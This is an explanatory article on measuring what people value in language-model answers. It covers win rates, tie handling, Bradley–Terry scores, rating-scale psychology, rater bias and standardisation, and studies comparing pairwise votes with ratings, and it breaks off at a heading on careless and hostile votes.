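# Win rates and user ratings as measures of what people value in language models

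## What are a win rate and a user rating?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, or prompt. A computer can check some replies, such as the answer to a sum or code that comes with tests. But it can't check much of what people ask for, like a cover letter or an explanation of inflation for a twelve-year-old, so evaluators have to ask people how good those replies are.

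Evaluators usually ask people to judge a model's answers in one of two ways. In a side-by-side evaluation, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. In a single-answer evaluation, a person rates one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7, and evaluators average many of these ratings into a mean rating. Both methods are meant to measure how much the answers are worth to the people who receive them.

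### How people cast votes

The best-known side-by-side votes come from a public website that researchers at UC Berkeley opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the voting works. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers next to each other without naming the models. The visitor can vote for the better answer, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

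The core procedure is still the same. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026, the same two models keep answering follow-up prompts until the user votes, and a new pair then appears. Users can also compare two models they choose by name, but Arena's *FAQ* explains that these votes don't count toward the public ranking because a famous name might sway the voter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and, by Arena's count, more than 82 million by mid-2026.

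Chiang and colleagues chose votes over scores because they reasoned that they could not hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard. Visitors who are asked which of two answers is better don't have to decide what a score of 5 means.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, collects votes during ordinary conversations. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally offers users a comparison between an answer from the model they are already talking to and one from another model, without showing which is which. Users can decline before seeing either answer. Those who accept choose "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad". Scale AI codes a preference for one answer as 1 or 0 and both kinds of tie as 0.5, so the coded data don't distinguish two good answers from two bad ones.

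### From votes to a win rate

The usual formula counts each tie as half a win. It appears, for example, in Cohere's *Command A* (2025), an AI company's technical report on its own language model:

> win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 prompts, and A's answer wins 48 of the comparisons, ties 12 and loses 40. A tie counts as half a win for each model, so A's win rate is (48 + 6) / 100 = 54% and B's is (40 + 6) / 100 = 46%. The two rates always add up to 100%, and at 50% neither model is ahead.

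Counting a tie as half a win is only a convention. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, discards ties and keeps the decisive votes, which would give A 48 wins out of 88, or 54.5%. An evaluator who cares only about outright wins could leave ties in the denominator and report 48%. With 12 ties, discarding them gives nearly the same figure as counting them as half wins, but ties are often far more common. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ties made up roughly 30–40% of the votes in three Arena datasets. A model with 36 wins, 40 ties and 24 losses has a win rate of 56% if ties count as half wins and 60% if they are discarded. Anyone comparing two published win rates should check that both treat ties the same way.

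A tie also isn't good evidence that two models are equally able. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grade the prompts of 3,000 comparisons for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. How close the two models were in the ranking made almost no difference to the chance of a tie. The likely explanation is that when both models get an easy question right, the voter has little reason to prefer either answer.

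A model's win rate also depends on its opponent and the prompts. On Cohere's general prompts, Command A had a win rate of 68.8% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 50.4% against OpenAI's GPT-4o. Against GPT-4.5 Preview, its win rate was 47.2% on the general prompts and 30.7% on prompts that called for reasoning.

The observed share is an estimate of a probability, which Lee defines as the chance that a randomly drawn evaluator prefers one model to the other under a given procedure. A hundred votes give only a rough estimate. For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, Lee's rule of thumb for the number of decisive votes is 2.63 divided by the square of the margin, where the margin is the amount by which the share exceeds one half. With 48 wins in 88 decisive votes, the margin is about 0.045, so the rule gives about 1,270 votes. The 54% in the example is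 therefore quite compatible with no difference between A and B.

### From scores to a mean rating

A rating is one person's score for one answer on a scale. For example, Cohere's annotators score each of two answers from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect) before comparing them. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in many chat products are a two-point scale. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, the mean rating is the share of ratings that are thumbs-up. This average excludes users who press neither button.

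The arithmetic is simpler than for wins:

> mean rating = sum of all ratings / number of ratings

If five users rate a model's answers 7, 6, 6, 5 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, the mean rating is 28 / 5 = 5.6. The calculation doesn't involve any other model. An evaluator can compare the 5.6 with a different model's mean rating from last month if the raters used the scale in the same way both times. That is a big assumption, because people differ in how generously they score.

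### Value, and the spacing of a scale

The value of an answer is how much it is worth to the person who receives it. The formal literature calls this utility. One could express it in minutes saved or in the money a person would pay for the answer. Value varies between users, between prompts, and between answers that one model gives to the same prompt on different runs. A model's mean value is the average over users, prompts and runs. Evaluators cannot measure it directly, so they rely on what people report.

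A vote is an ordinal measure, because the evaluator learns which answer the person values more but not how much more. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since the runner in second place may be a stride or a minute behind the winner. A cardinal measure, such as finishing time, also records the size of each difference, so it makes sense to add or average the differences.

Ratings are cardinal only if equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in value. The step from 1 to 2 might separate a useless answer from one with a workable idea, while the step from 6 to 7 might reflect only smoother wording. Suppose that for one user, answers rated 1, 2, 6 and 7 save 0, 20, 55 and 60 minutes respectively. If model A gets a 2 and a 6 and model B gets a 1 and a 7, both have a mean rating of 4, but A's answers save an average of 37.5 minutes and B's save 30.

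Averaging ratings therefore assumes that equal steps on the scale stand for roughly equal steps in value. This may hold well enough for a given scale and group of raters, but it does not follow from the ratings being numbers.

This problem has existed since the psychologist Rensis Likert introduced the format in 1932 to measure attitudes. *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction* (Ferguson, 1941) describes how subjects chose one of five responses to each statement, from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove", and how researchers could give the degrees of agreement the "arbitrary values, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5". Total scores based on these values correlated at 0.99 with totals from a more laborious scoring method. But much of the uneven spacing can average out in a total over many statements, so the result is less reassuring for an evaluator who has a single score for a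 single answer.

### The Bradley–Terry model

With two models, one win rate is enough. With fifty there are 1,225 possible pairs, and evaluators would rather have one number per model. Arena and Scale AI both get it from the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each model a score s and assumes that

> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If the scores are equal, exp(0) = 1 and each model wins half the time. If A leads by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.368, and A wins with probability 1 / 1.368, or 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88%. The formula also runs backwards: a win rate of 54% corresponds to a lead of ln(0.54 / 0.46), about 0.16.

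Win probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Evaluators therefore have to choose a reference point. Scale AI sets Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000 points and scores the other models relative to it. Evaluators often also rescale the scores to resemble the Elo ratings of chess players. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

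The formula follows from a simple account of how people choose. Each time a person looks at an answer, their impression of it equals the model's score plus a random disturbance, and they pick the answer with the stronger impression. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance of picking A is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general derivation that covers choices among many items.

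The scores are commonly called "utilities", which can easily mislead a newcomer. They are measured relative to the randomness in people's choices. A lead of 1 for model A means that people pick its answers over the other model's 73% of the time, whether those answers save them an hour or ten seconds.

The idea of a noisy impression comes from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) imagined an observer comparing handwriting specimens, each with a place on a "psychological continuum" of excellence. He assumed the noise followed a normal distribution, which gives probabilities that differ little in practice from the logistic ones. Fang and colleagues trace the logistic version to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wrote in 1929 of the "playing strengths" of tournament competitors. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave the model its later standard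 form in 1952.

### Two targets

Draw a user and a prompt at random, and let vA and vB be the value to that user of model A's answer and of model B's. If people vote for the answer they value more, an evaluator who reports a win rate is estimating

> P(vA > vB) + 0.5 × P(vA = vB)

which is the probability that the user prefers A's answer, with ties split evenly. An evaluator who wants to know which model delivers more value is after a different quantity,

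> E[vA] − E[vB]

where E stands for the average over users, prompts and runs. This is the difference in mean value, and a difference in mean ratings estimates it, up to the units of the scale, to the extent that equal steps in rating stand for equal steps in value. In the win probability each comparison contributes only its direction. In the difference of means it contributes its size as well.

Equal vote shares need not mean equal differences in perceived quality. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) works through a case with three specimens in which 71% of judgments favour B over A and 71% favour C over B, although one of the two gaps in perceived excellence is only two-thirds the size of the other. This happens because people's impressions of some specimens vary more than their impressions of others. With language models, the model that people prefer more often can even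 have the lower mean value.

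## Why do people give inconsistent absolute scores?

Raters often use the same scale differently from one time to the next, partly because people are bad at placing a single item on a scale. They struggle even with musical tones, where there is a right answer.

### Putting a number on a tone

Psychologists study this with a task called absolute identification. A listener hears one tone from a fixed, numbered set and has to give its number. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) describes an experiment in which listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four. With five or more, they often made mistakes, even though the experimenter told them the correct number after every response.

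Miller measured performance in bits, where n bits are enough to pick one of 2ⁿ equally likely options. However many tones there were, the listeners' responses carried at most about 2.5 bits, as if they could sort tones without error into about six classes. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness and 1.9 for saltiness, and it averaged 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories, over all the scales Miller reviewed. Changing the range of the tones by a factor of about 20 made little difference, so similarity between neighbouring tones didn't explain the limit. Miller pointed out that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales on the hunch that finer ones add little, and that the results for pitch support this.

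Language model answers differ from one another in many more ways than audible tones do. Miller found that people can tell more things apart when those things differ in more than one respect, and people can recognise hundreds of faces. Observers managed 3.25 bits for a pointer's position on a line but 4.6 for a dot's position in a square. A rating scale, though, makes the rater reduce accuracy, tone, length and everything else to a single dimension.

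People identify a tone far more accurately when they can compare it with the one just before it. In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) had 120 students identify tones from sets of 6, 8 or 10 and showed them the correct number after each response. Whatever the size of the set, the responses carried only 1.3 to 1.5 bits of information, which is equivalent to telling fewer than three tones apart perfectly. But when a tone in the ten-tone sets came twice in a row, the students identified the repeat correctly more than 98% of the time. They mistook the direction of change from one tone to the next in 1.2% of responses. Their answers also leaned towards the previous tone and away from tones heard a few trials before that.

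Stewart and colleagues conclude that listeners estimate how far a tone is from the last one and add that difference to the last tone's number, rather than looking the tone up on a stored scale. An earlier experiment supports this account. Listeners identified eight loudness levels, and each sound was randomly either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed, the previous sound influenced the response less, but listeners were also less accurate. If the previous sound merely distracted people from a stored scale, they should have been more accurate when its influence weakened.

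People who rate a language model's answers are never told the correct score, because there isn't one. Stewart and colleagues assume that a listener judging tones without such feedback bases each response on their previous one, and they simulated 100,000 trials with ten tones. With feedback, the simulated responses carried 1.23 bits of information about the current tone, and the previous response accounted for a further 0.05 bits. Without feedback, the tone accounted for 0.73 bits and the previous response for a further 0.82, so the previous response mattered more than the tone. Real listeners also rely more on their previous response when they get no feedback.

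Psychologists still dispute whether relative judgment is the full explanation. Brown, Marley and Lacouture argued in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007) that the theory fails to predict how accurate people are after a large jump between tones. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that it does predict the effect but underestimates its size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents later experiments as evidence against the theory. People clearly keep some memory of absolute magnitudes, since their judgments on one day lean towards the scale they used the day before. But the dispute is about the mechanism, and on either account what a person has just seen or heard affects their score.

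### Order, drift and the top of the scale

Order also affects the scores people give to text. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found clear order effects in three datasets of judgments by online workers. After a terrible answer, a mediocre one may score higher because it looks good by comparison, or lower because the rater stays in the lower part of the scale. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues) also found that annotators' judgments change with the order of the items. *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli* (Stewart, Brown and Chater) found strong order effects even when people only had to sort stimuli into categories, so a two-point scale does not avoid the problem.

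If every rater scores model A before model B, an evaluator can't separate the effect of order from the difference between the models. Randomising the order solves this on average, though each score still depends on what came before it.

Raters also change over longer periods. Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) note in *You are an expert annotator* that a rater who has seen more examples may reinterpret part of the scale. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that the mix of annotators can easily shift over time, so evaluators often have to re-rate existing chatbots alongside a new one.

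Rising expectations probably add to this drift. A person who was impressed by a tidy, fluent paragraph in 2023 has seen many since, and may now give a 4 to an answer that once earned a 6. Suppose a model's mean rating falls from 5.6 to 5.2 over a year. The model may have got worse, its users may have become harder to please, or different people may be using it. The evaluator can check by asking this year's raters to score some of last year's answers. If those answers also score 0.4 lower than they did last year, the drop comes from a change in the raters.

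Many scores can also end up at the top of the scale. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one reviewer who awards five stars to any product that is "not bad" and another who saves five stars for products that exceed expectations. The first reviewer can't show that one good product is much better than another. Likewise, if an answer that saves someone 20 minutes already gets a 7 out of 7, an answer that saves them an hour can't score higher. As models improve, more of their answers reach the top score, so ratings miss more of their progress.

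Some people overuse the middle of a scale rather than the top. The students who identified tones did this, even though every tone came up equally often. Bagdon and colleagues describe raters as preferring particular intervals of a scale, and those preferences differ from person to person.

### The same person, twice

Some inconsistency remains even when neither the rater nor the item changes. Researchers measure it with test–retest studies, in which people score the same things again. In spring 2011, for example, 306 users of the film site Moviepilot gave 6,299 new scores to films they had already rated.

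When people re-rate films on a five-star scale, their new scores typically differ from their old ones by about 0.56 to 0.82 stars, measured as the root-mean-square difference (the square root of the average squared difference). If each score is a stable opinion plus an independent random error, this difference includes two errors, so the standard deviation of one error is the difference divided by √2. That is roughly 0.4 to 0.6 stars, which is a lot on a scale with only four steps. This limits how accurate recommendation systems can be, because even a perfect model of someone's taste can't predict the random part of their next rating.

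These figures are only rough guides to random error. They can understate it, because people who remember their first score may repeat it. They can also overstate it, because people's tastes change, and two different scores may both have been accurate when they were given.

Averaging ratings removes much of the random variation in scores. Han and colleagues collected ten ratings for each of 100 Amazon product reviews, on a seven-point scale of how positive the reviewer felt. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all the variation in scores comes from differences between the items. It was 0.74 for a single rating and 0.96 for the average of ten. But the raters were judging how somebody else felt, which is largely clear from the review. They would probably agree less about how much they personally value an answer.

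### A model of the rater

Averaging many scores from one person doesn't remove that person's habits. A simple way to describe those habits is

> score from rater i = aᵢ + bᵢ × value + error

Here aᵢ is the rater offset, a person's tendency to score everything higher or lower than other people do. The stretch, bᵢ, is the number of points the person adds for each extra unit of value. The error is whatever changes from one occasion to the next, including order effects.

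Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same three answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and each answer saves both of them the same amount of time. Ana's offset is 5 and she adds 0.1 points per minute saved. Ben's offset is 1 and he adds 0.2. With no error at all, they give these scores:

| Minutes saved | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 7 | 5 |

Ana and Ben agree on which answer in every pair is better and on how many minutes each answer saves. But Ana gives the useless answer a 5, while Ben gives a 5 to the best of the three. If Ana rates the useless answer and Ben rates the one that saves ten minutes, the useless answer gets the higher score, 5 to 3.

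How much damage this does depends on who rates what. If each rater scores both models, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other:

> difference for rater i = bᵢ × (value of A − value of B) + error

Taking the difference between two scores from the same person cancels out their tendency to score high or low overall, but not how widely they spread their scores. Ben's opinion therefore counts for twice as much as Ana's in the average difference, only because he uses more of the scale.

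If different people rate each model and the evaluator assigns them at random, the offsets average out, but slowly. Suppose offsets have a standard deviation of 1 point and 100 people rate each model. The offsets alone then give the difference between the two means a standard error of √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14 points, and halving that error takes four times as many raters. If people choose which model to use, collecting more ratings may not help, because one model may attract more generous users.

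### What standardising repairs

The usual remedy is to standardise each person's scores before averaging them:

> standardised score = (score − rater's mean score) / standard deviation of the rater's scores

Suppose Ana scores three answers 5, 6 and 7, and Ben scores the same answers 1, 3 and 5. Ana's mean is 6 and her standard deviation is 0.82. Ben's are 3 and 1.63. Subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation turns both sets of scores into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, which removes the disagreement. This works when one rater's scores can be turned into the other's by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, provided both raters have scored the same answers and there is little error.

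Standardising works badly when each person gives only a few ratings. A single rating equals the rater's mean and has a standard deviation of zero, so the formula gives 0/0. With two different ratings, the higher one always becomes 1 and the lower one −1, whether the rater gave a 3 and a 4 or a 1 and a 7. This discards the strength of preference, which was the reason for collecting ratings. Even with several ratings, the estimates of a person's mean and spread can be so noisy that standardising makes the scores worse. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, a program chair of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning, who tried normalising the conference reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful".

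Standardising can also erase real differences when people rate different answers. Suppose Cara and Dan use the scale in the same way, but Cara rates only model A and Dan only model B. Cara's answers save her 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and Dan's save him 0, 10 and 20. After standardising, both models have a mean of zero, and A's 20-minute advantage disappears. A smaller version of this error occurs when one rater happens to get easier prompts. An evaluator can avoid it by having raters score some of the same answers, then estimating the raters' habits and the answers' values together. Without any overlap, the evaluator can't tell from the scores alone whether a rater was generous or saw good answers.

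Finally, a person's scale may be uneven, so that a one-point gap means more in some parts of the scale than in others. Suppose Eve rates the three answers from Ana and Ben's example 1, 6 and 7, because she cares much more about whether an answer helps at all than about how much it helps. Her standardised scores are −1.40, 0.51 and 0.89, while Ana's and Ben's are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Shifting and stretching her scores can't make them match theirs. Bunching at the top is an extreme case of this unevenness, and when two answers both get a 7, no correction can recover the difference between them.

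### When the scale could have any shape

Wang and Shah asked what an evaluator can still learn from scores if each rater may use any scale that gives higher scores to better items. In their simplest case, two items are randomly assigned to two raters, one each. If one rater's scores always fall between 0 and 1 and the other's between 1 and 2, the item with the higher score is the one the more lenient rater scored, so picking that item identifies the better one only half the time.

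Wang and Shah prove that when each person rates only one of the two items, choosing the item with the higher mean or median score isn't guaranteed to beat a coin toss, however many people take part, because each new rater may distort the scale in a new way. This is a worst case, in which an adversary can choose the distortions, and real raters' distortions are unlikely to be that harmful. Still, trusting a mean rating requires some assumption about how people use the scale.

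It would be natural to conclude that only the order of one person's scores is worth keeping. Wang and Shah show that this goes too far. Their rule picks the higher-scored item with a probability that rises with the gap d between the two scores, for example

> P(pick the higher-scored item) = ½ × (1 + d / (1 + d))

Suppose two items are worth 0.8 and 0.3. One rater reports these values exactly, and a lenient rater adds 1. If the lenient rater gets the worse item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3. The worse item is ahead by 0.5, and the rule picks the better item with probability 0.33. If the lenient rater gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3. The better item is ahead by 1.5, and the probability rises to 0.80. Each assignment is equally likely, so the rule picks the better item about 57% of the time. It does better than chance whenever both raters give better items higher scores, because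 if the worse item comes out ahead, swapping the raters would put the better item ahead by a larger gap.

The advantage is small. With two honest raters, the gap would be 0.5 and the rule would succeed only 67% of the time, whereas simply picking the higher score would always be right. The proof also assumes that each person's scores match their own ranking of the items. Wang and Shah expect this of conference reviewers and lab participants, who take time over each judgment, but not necessarily of online workers who rush through many small tasks.

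## Are pairwise preferences more reliable than ratings?

Much of the advantage of pairwise preferences comes from having the same person judge both answers, whereas two ratings often come from different people. An evaluator can get the same benefit from ratings by asking each person to score both answers.

### What cancels when one person judges both answers

As the last section showed, a rater's offset cancels when the same person scores both answers. It also can't change which answer that person votes for, because it raises or lowers their impressions of both equally.

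Suppose offsets have a standard deviation of 1.0 point and the other error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.7. To keep things simple, suppose also that everyone values the answers equally and spreads their scores equally widely. The difference between the two mean ratings then has an error variance of

> two separate groups of n people: 2 × (1.0² + 0.7²) / n = 2.98 / n
>
> one group of n people who score both answers: 2 × 0.7² / n = 0.98 / n

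Each separate group must therefore be about three times as large as a single group that scores both answers. For a standard error of 0.1 points, the evaluator needs either 98 people who score both answers or two groups of 298 people who score one answer each.

The 98 people in this example gave both answers ordinary ratings, and the evaluator subtracted one rating from the other, so nobody said directly which answer was better. If a study finds that votes agree more than ratings from different people do, the whole reason may be that each vote comes from one person judging both answers.

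In a side-by-side vote, unlike a pair of ratings, the person also sees both answers together, which may reduce the remaining error. Listeners in the last section likewise did much better when they could compare a tone with the one before it. The person also only has to choose the better answer, so it doesn't matter how widely they spread their scores or how uneven their scale is.

But a vote discards the size of the difference. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the answers are closely matched, recording only the direction keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the difference between two scores. If voters' impressions are as noisy as scorers', the evaluator needs about 154 voters to match the 98 people who scored both answers, still far fewer than the 596 people in two separate groups. Votes are more precise than two scores from the same person only if comparing the answers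 cuts the error variance by more than 36%.

### Seeing both answers and choosing between them

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) comes close to separating these effects. The same three professional translators judged each translation in three ways. They marked and graded errors in one translation at a time, did the same with two translations side by side, and compared two side by side and said only which was better. The researchers then measured how well the translators agreed on which translation was better, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

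| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors, two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choose the better of two side by side | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Agreement was highest when the translators saw both versions and graded each one. Choosing the better version without marking errors raised agreement by only 0.01 to 0.02 over judging one version at a time. Agreement was low throughout, partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

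The translators were more consistent when they saw both versions together. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same mistake, the translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the versions separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Song and colleagues suggest that choosing without marking errors is harder because the translator has to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once, but they estimate that it is about a third cheaper.

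An older set of experiments, reported in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), gives more support to pairwise comparisons. The paper tested the argument that scores must contain at least as much information as comparisons, because two scores can be turned into an order but an order can't be turned back into scores. This is true only if the scores are as accurate as direct comparisons.

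The researchers gave seven tasks to online workers, 100 per task, and randomly assigned each worker to score items or to compare them. They then turned each worker's scores for consecutive items into an order. Since both scores came from the same person, offsets cancelled in both versions of the task. Their follow-up paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), contains revised error rates:

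| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement between workers. Comparing did better than rating on six of the seven tasks, but the large gains were in judging circles and piano notes. In the two tasks most like judging a chatbot's answer, image relevance and taglines, the differences were small, and one favored comparing while the other favored rating.

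### Best-worst scaling and other direct tests

The strongest result in favour of comparisons comes from best-worst scaling, in which a person sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C beat D. The two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used rating scales and best-worst scaling to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases sound. For the rating scale, twenty workers rated each term from one to nine. For best-worst scaling, workers picked the most positive and most negative of four terms, and each term's score was the percentage of times they picked it as most positive minus the percentage as most negative. Each method used about 64,000 judgments.

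To measure reliability, the researchers repeatedly split the judgments into two random halves, ranked the terms using each half and correlated the two rankings. This split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much wider for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where reliability was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. The researchers also had workers rate 180 of the terms twice, and 37% of the repeated ratings differed from the first.

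Best-worst scaling was as reliable with three judgments per term as ratings were with ten. But this comparison overstates the saving in effort, because each best-worst judgment involves reading four terms and making two choices. Three judgments per term therefore mean reading 12 terms for every term on the list, compared with 10 for ratings. The reading hardly matters for single words, but four long answers from language models take much longer to read. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also averaged the raw ratings without correcting for how generous or strict each rater was, which may explain part of the gap.

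*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods on the same 100 people, who judged how human-like an animated speaker's gestures were. Each participant compared ten pairs of videos and rated the videos in those pairs from 1 to 5. The reliability of a 12-person average was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. For one person's judgment, a chance-corrected measure gave only 0.23 and 0.14. A comparison took about 25 seconds, against 31 for rating both videos. Both methods detected the larger difference in quality between the gesture systems. However, the reliability measure required raters to agree on the actual scores, so differences in how generously people scored lowered the ratings' reliability. Subtracting each person's score for one video from their score for the other would have removed those differences.

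Comparisons don't always do better than ratings when people judge whole conversations. In 2022, Smith and colleagues tested five evaluation methods by comparing the larger BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, with a version that could give shorter replies, a much smaller version, and a version without training on dialogue. The table shows how often the larger BlenderBot won when people judged which model they would prefer to talk to. For the two rating methods, the researchers drew ratings at random for each model and counted how often the larger BlenderBot's were higher.

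| Opponent | Choose a reply at each turn | Choose between chats with people | Choose between chats of each bot with itself | Rate each reply | Rate the whole chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Much smaller model | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

Smith and colleagues expected the larger BlenderBot to be better, so they treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. By that standard, a different method was best for each opponent. Comparing replies worked well when they differed in length, probably because the difference is obvious side by side. This sensitivity doesn't necessarily make the method more valid, since a voter may pick the longer reply without getting more from it. The 93% also overstates the model's lead, because it is the share of conversations in which the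 model won more turns than its opponent. The model won 80% of individual turns.

When the researchers repeated the evaluation, ratings of whole chats varied more than results from the other methods. The chatbots they tested were far weaker than today's models, so the individual win rates are mainly of historical interest.

### When ratings hold up

Ratings can be very consistent when the answers differ a lot in quality. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 answers from 0 to 100. The correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967. The intraclass correlation, which is also lower when some people score more generously than others, was 0.996 for the nine-person average. The study had no pairwise version for comparison.

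The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny and very weak by current standards. Half of them were 77 characters or shorter, and many of the questions tested facts, mathematics or reasoning. People can agree that a short wrong answer deserves a low score much more easily than they could score two competent cover letters consistently.

The range of quality has a large effect on correlation. If two raters make independent errors of the same size, then

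> correlation between raters = spread² / (spread² + error²)

where the spread is the standard deviation of quality across the answers. A correlation of 0.967 means that the spread is about 5.4 times the error. If the same raters made equally large errors on answers with one-fifth of that spread, the correlation would fall to about 0.54. A high correlation on a mixed set of good and terrible answers therefore says little about whether ratings can separate two good models.

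A person can rate consistently and still disagree with other people. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar two answers were from 1 to 5. When they repeated some ratings after a delay, with the answers in reverse order, 53 of the 72 ratings stayed the same and none moved by more than one point. But agreement between people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.37 for overall similarity. It was 0.61 for similarity of form, which includes visible features such as lists and headings. These people were judging how similar the answers were, rather than how much they valued them.

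Ratings are sometimes unreliable because of how the rater reports a judgment. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had language models judge political texts, such as how negative a campaign advertisement was. They used scores derived from people's pairwise choices as a benchmark. Scores derived from the models' own pairwise choices matched this benchmark better than the models' direct ratings from 1 to 9, because the direct ratings bunched around a few values.

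A language model used as a rater assigns a probability to every possible score before it prints one. When researchers averaged the scores from 1 to 9, weighted by these probabilities, direct scoring did as well as pairwise comparison or better, because the average kept finer distinctions that a single printed score loses. This result comes from language models, though, and human raters don't supply a probability for each score.

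### How reliable is one vote?

Individual votes are noisy, even when people judge answers to their own questions. In a study reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair used stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. They did so for 74% of the pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% of those where they had called it "slightly better".

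A repeat rate of 68% is roughly what we would expect if people voted for the answer they really preferred 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This calculation ignores ties, and the 68% is imprecise because it comes from only ten people. Still, the lower rate for slight preferences makes sense, because a small random change in someone's impression can reverse a narrow preference.

How often people agree with each other depends heavily on the question. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed only 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive, when guessing would give 50%. By contrast, in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators used explicit criteria to sort 100 comparisons into four categories, and all three chose the same category for 70 of them. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was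 0.71.

Even careful raters can still disagree about which answer is better. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, recruited four computer science students to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. Their agreement was low, with Fleiss' kappa ranging from about −0.12 to 0.27 across five criteria and four pairs of models. Not all such disagreement is error, because people may want different things from an answer.

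Averaging many votes can give a very repeatable result. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, had a split-half reliability of 0.966 for unlabeled advertisements and 0.975 for labeled ones. But any bias the voters share, such as a liking for longer answers, affects both halves equally, so it doesn't lower this figure.

### Careless and hostile votes

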